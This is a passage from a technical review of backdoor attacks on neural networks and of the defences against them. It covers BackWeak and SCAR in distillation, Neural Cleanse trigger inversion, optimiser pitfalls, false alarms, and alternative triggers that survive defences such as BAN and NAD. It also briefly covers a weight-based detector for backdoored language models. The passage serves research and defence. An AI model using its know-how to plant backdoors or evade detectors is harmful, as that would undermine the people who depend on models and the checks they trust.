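The control shows that 35 points of the success rate depended on the alteration. This is a lower bound on what the planted response could achieve alone. Where δ already fooled the clean model, the altered model may have kept the old weakness, learned the new association, or both, and its answer is the same in each case. A trigger with no effect on the clean model might also have reached 95% after the same training.

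Testing δ on the independently trained models helps explain the 60% success rate. If δ succeeds about as often on them, it exploits a weakness that such models share. If it succeeds only 5% of the time on them, the weakness is specific to the weights the attacker started from. The altered model may have inherited that weakness, but the attacker did not plant it.

A stricter control gives a copy of the clean model the same extra training without the trigger, because extra training can itself make a model easier or harder to fool. The researcher should also run the altered model on inputs without the trigger, since a badly damaged model may output the target class for almost any input.

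### Triggers that worked before the attack

Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, ran the clean-model control on attacks against knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to copy the outputs of a large "teacher". The attacker publishes a backdoored teacher and hopes that its students inherit the backdoor. Wang and Zhao suspected that earlier attacks of this kind succeeded mostly because of their optimised triggers, rather than because students had inherited a backdoor.

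They compared their attack, BackWeak, with an earlier one, ADBA. BackWeak also optimises a trigger, but limits how well the trigger may work on the clean teacher. It then plants the backdoor by gently fine-tuning that teacher. The table gives success rates in per cent. The "after attack" figures for students come from students of the backdoored teacher. ImageNet-50 is a set of 50 ImageNet classes.

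| Model | ADBA trigger, clean | ADBA trigger, after attack | BackWeak trigger, clean | BackWeak trigger, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 teacher | 94.4 | 97.6 | 4.9 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 student | 95.6 | 91.6 | 3.7 | 97.5 |
| ImageNet-50 teacher | 1.2 | 90.1 | 5.8 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet-50 student | 0.8 | 62.0 | 2.5 | 81.4 |

On CIFAR-10, ADBA's trigger worked almost as often on the clean teacher as on the backdoored one. Wang and Zhao tested nine combinations of student network and distillation method, and in six of them the trigger worked better on students of a clean teacher than on students of a backdoored one. ADBA's high success rate on CIFAR-10 is therefore little evidence of a backdoor.

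ADBA's ImageNet-50 figures only look like the opposite case. The trigger had almost no effect on the clean teacher, but the attack reduced the teacher's accuracy on ordinary images from 74.1% to 27.3%. Adding the trigger raised the share of images that the damaged teacher assigned to the target class by only 17.6 percentage points, to 90.1%, which implies that the teacher assigned about 73% of images to that class without any trigger.

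Wang and Zhao call this increase in target-class predictions the trigger-induced target gain, and they count a trigger as weak if its gain on a clean model is at most about 10 points. BackWeak's trigger had a gain of 3.2 points on the clean CIFAR-10 teacher, and planting the backdoor lowered accuracy by less than 3 points. A backdoor can therefore survive distillation without an adversarial trigger. Even a plain white 5-by-5-pixel square, with a gain of 0.6 points, had a success rate of 98.5% on the altered teacher and 75% to 91% on its students.

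A stronger trigger still made the attack more successful. When Wang and Zhao loosened BackWeak's limits on the trigger for ImageNet-50, the gain on the clean teacher rose from 6.7 to 21.3 points, while success on one type of student rose from 42.8% to 88.8%. The student's increase was about three times the clean teacher's, so the trigger's original effect does more than add to the planted one. It may also make the association easier to learn or pass on.

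They also examined SCAR, an attack whose backdoor is meant to stay inactive in the teacher and appear only in the student. Their simplified version finds a trigger that fools clean models, then trains the teacher to classify triggered images correctly. The next table shows the effect of the perturbation budget on CIFAR-10, and its last column gives the range across three distillation methods.

| ε (0–255 scale) | Gain on the clean teacher (points) | Success on students of the altered teacher (%) |
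|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.4 | 4.5–4.9 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 30–34 |
| 24 | 88.0 | 61–69 |
| 32 | 89.8 | 84–88 |

The attack worked well on students only with triggers that already fooled the clean teacher. When BackWeak's weak trigger replaced the optimised one, the attack succeeded on the students only about 2% of the time. This suggests that altering the teacher masks an ordinary weakness, which then reappears in the student.

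The evidence against the published attacks is less direct than the evidence about the triggers. Wang and Zhao had to write their own version of ADBA because its code was not public, and their version of SCAR omits the simulated student and the computationally intensive joint optimisation. Their results show that a strong adversarial trigger can produce figures similar to SCAR's without those components, but not that the components have no effect in the full attack.

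### Trigger inversion

A defender can use the same kind of optimisation to look for a backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues described the best-known version of this search, trigger inversion, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). Trigger inversion requires the model's gradients and a set of correctly labelled clean inputs, but not the poisoned training data.

The defender doesn't know the target class, so the method tries each class in turn:

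1. Choose a class c and treat it as the possible target.
2. Find a small mask m and a pattern δ that together make the model assign clean inputs from other classes to c.
3. Repeat for every class, then look for a class whose mask is unusually small.

Step 2 applies the trigger to a patch in the same way as an attacker would, x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ, and solves

minimise over m and δ: E[ J(x′, c) ] + λ‖m‖₁.

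The first term lowers the loss for class c, the second keeps the mask small, and λ balances the two. The model's weights stay fixed during the optimisation.

Step 3 relies on the shortcut that a backdoor creates. Without a backdoor, making the model classify every kind of image as a "7" takes a large change. If a small patch does it in a backdoored model, the smallest successful change can be no larger than that patch. The defender computes an "anomaly index" for each class, which is the distance between its mask size and the median divided by the typical deviation, and flags the model if a class with a small mask has an index above 2. For example, if the median size is 50, the typical deviation is 10 and one class needs a mask of 9, its index is 4.1.

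In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) found gaps of about this size. They trained 50 clean CIFAR-10 networks and 50 with a backdoor triggered by a 2-by-2-pixel patch. The Neural Cleanse triggers averaged 51.6 in size for the clean networks and 8.7 for the backdoored ones. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the clean networks and 45 of the backdoored ones.

Their own method computes a targeted universal perturbation from 300 images and then shrinks it with a mask. It detected 49 of the 50 backdoored networks, again with no false alarms. In a backdoored model, a universal perturbation tends to follow the planted shortcut, so reaching the target class takes a smaller change than reaching the others. The similarity between triggers and universal perturbations makes high success rates hard to interpret, but it also gives defenders a way to search for backdoors.

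### Why the optimiser matters

If the search misses the smallest trigger, the backdoored class may not stand out. Tao and colleagues traced this problem in Neural Cleanse to the product of the mask and the pattern. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the triggered input. By the chain rule, ignoring the size penalty, the gradients for pixel i are

mᵢgᵢ for the pattern, and gᵢ(δᵢ − xᵢ) for the mask.

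Suppose brightening a pixel would lower the loss, but the current pattern is darker than the image there. Applying the dark pattern raises the loss, so descent shrinks the mask at that pixel. If the mask reaches zero before the pattern becomes bright enough, the pattern's gradient is also zero, and the search fails to find the bright pixel. Momentum could move the pattern a little further, but without any new gradient. Xu and colleagues observed a similar problem in Neural Cleanse, whose random starting pattern hardly changed during the search.

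Tao and colleagues removed the mask. In their method, each pixel has one variable for brightening and another for darkening, and the optimiser minimises the total change directly. They compared it with Neural Cleanse on a clean CIFAR-10 network, looking for a pattern that would make the network classify images of planes as dogs. Their pattern changed 39 of the 1,024 pixels and succeeded on 83% of the images, while the Neural Cleanse pattern changed 725 pixels and succeeded on 66%.

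The better optimiser also improved detection, though how much it helps depends on the backdoor. WaNet is a backdoor attack that bends the whole image slightly instead of adding a patch. On four published WaNet models, each for a different dataset, Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74, so it missed all four. The new method gave indices between 2.25 and 3.15 and detected them all. On 300 models from a detection competition, however, putting the new optimiser into a scanner that was already nearly 90% accurate improved its accuracy by only 2%.

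### False alarms and missed backdoors

The 39-pixel pattern came from a clean network. Tao and colleagues also found an 822-pixel pattern, covering less than 2% of the image, that made an ImageNet network with ordinary training classify 70% of sea turtle images as kangaroos. Each pattern had to work on only one source class, which is easier than working on all of them, but the results show how small a natural trigger can be. If images are much easier to push into one class of a clean model than into the others, inversion may wrongly flag the model as backdoored. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoor detection, treats such natural vulnerabilities as a primary source of false alarms.

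A backdoored model can also have natural weaknesses, and the search may find one of them instead of the planted trigger. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the search reconstructs the wings of the "airplane" class. If the resulting mask is no smaller than those for other classes, the backdoor goes unnoticed. Neural Cleanse missed all 15 networks with an "input-aware" backdoor, whose trigger changes from image to image, while the method based on universal perturbations detected all 15. Inversion also does worse when a backdoor responds only to inputs very close to its exact trigger, because the surrounding inputs give the search little gradient to follow. In *Gradient Shaping* (2024), Zhu, Tang and colleagues found this pattern across ten attacks.

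Overall accuracy can hide these misses. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) points out that clean classes usually far outnumber backdoored ones. If a model has one backdoored class out of ten, a detector that flags nothing classifies 90% of the classes correctly but misses the backdoor. A study therefore needs to report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

Defenders can also set a threshold using models known to be clean, but the choice of models matters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector for language models that examines weight changes instead of reconstructing a trigger. The detector gave no false alarms on clean models that shared one training recipe, but it flagged two of six clean models in a test that varied the recipe. Both were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical clean size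 removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test.

Testing an inverted trigger on an independent clean model can also help to interpret it. If the pattern works equally well there, it is probably a natural universal perturbation. If it works only on the suspect model, a backdoor is more likely, although the pattern could still exploit a natural weakness of those particular weights. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) objects to methods that need clean models because a defender who has one for the task could simply use it. The comparison is therefore most useful for researchers testing attacks and detectors, or for defenders whose only clean model is too weak to replace the suspect one.

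### Alternative triggers

Even a correctly reconstructed trigger may not be enough to repair a model. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) searched backdoored image classifiers for other patterns that lead to the attacker's class. They used four types of backdoor, including a fixed patch and WaNet, on three image datasets.

Their search uses the network's internal features, the list of numbers that its last layer turns into class scores. They average the features of clean images and of the same images with the original trigger, and take the difference as the "backdoor direction", d. For each new image, the search then takes sign steps to maximise

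−J(x, c) + β⟨φ(x), d⟩,

where φ(x) is the feature vector of the perturbed image, ⟨φ(x), d⟩ measures how far it extends along d, and β, set to 1, is the weight of that term. The main experiments used 200 steps and ε = 32/255. The search needs the original trigger to compute d, so it is a way to study a known backdoor, and a defender could not use it to discover an unknown one.

On a CIFAR-10 network with a WaNet backdoor, untargeted PGD made the network output the attacker's class for 1.03% of images, while the feature-guided search did so for 100%. Untargeted PGD only has to leave the correct class, so it usually crosses the nearest decision boundary, and the attacker's class was rarely on the other side. A defender who runs an untargeted attack and finds no favoured class therefore cannot rule out a backdoor.

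The gap is weak evidence for the value of feature guidance, since untargeted PGD had only 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. With the same settings, targeted PGD reached the attacker's class on 99.07% of images, so choosing the target accounts for nearly all of the difference. At ε = 32/255, targeted PGD did at least as well as the feature-guided search in all 12 combinations of dataset and backdoor on the same type of network. Feature guidance does align the perturbed images more closely with d, which is its main purpose.

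Abad and colleagues then applied defences to the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. BAN fine-tunes a network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD fine-tunes it to match the internal attention patterns of a clean teacher. The table gives the range of success rates, in per cent, across the four backdoors.

| Defence | Original trigger | Feature-guided search |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 9–21 | 74–87 |
| NAD | 8–10 | 63–85 |

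They explain the difference by noting that a backdoor spans two parts of the network. The earlier layers turn the trigger into a shift along d, and the last layer turns that shift into a higher score for the attacker's class. A defender can stop the old trigger from causing the shift by retraining the network on triggered images with correct labels. But if the last layer still responds to d, any other pattern that causes the same shift will produce the attacker's class. Fine-tuning left a similar remnant in the TrojanTO model, whose triggered actions stayed close to the target.

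Abad and colleagues directly moved the features of 100 clean images along d. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% when the shift was 60% as large as the one the original trigger causes. This supports their account of how the backdoor works before any defence is applied. Comparing d with the direction towards ordinary images of the target class would be a useful further check, because moving features far enough towards those images should also change the model's prediction.

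The clean-model baselines show only that the original triggers were not ordinary adversarial perturbations. When Abad and colleagues applied those triggers to clean networks, success rates were near chance, about 10% on CIFAR-10. But they report no targeted search on clean networks, and the alternative triggers differ for every image, which makes them much like ordinary adversarial inputs. The budget of 32/255 is also large. Dong and colleagues' targeted attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on the unmodified networks that supplied their gradients, although they used a larger budget, 48/255, and tested on ImageNet.

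The results contain some indirect evidence that the backdoors affect how easily targeted attacks succeed. At ε = 8/255, targeted PGD succeeded on 97% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images for three of the backdoors, but on only 22% for the input-aware one. The networks had the same design and target class, so ordinary adversarial weakness alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap. But without a clean network for comparison, the gap could mean either that three backdoors made the target class easier to reach or that the fourth made it harder.

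The same uncertainty applies to the repaired networks, where a success rate of 63% to 87% after a defence could come from a surviving backdoor, from weaknesses that any such network has, or from both. NAD needs a clean teacher, which Abad and colleagues trained on unpoisoned data. Running the targeted search on that teacher with the same budget and number of steps would provide the missing control.
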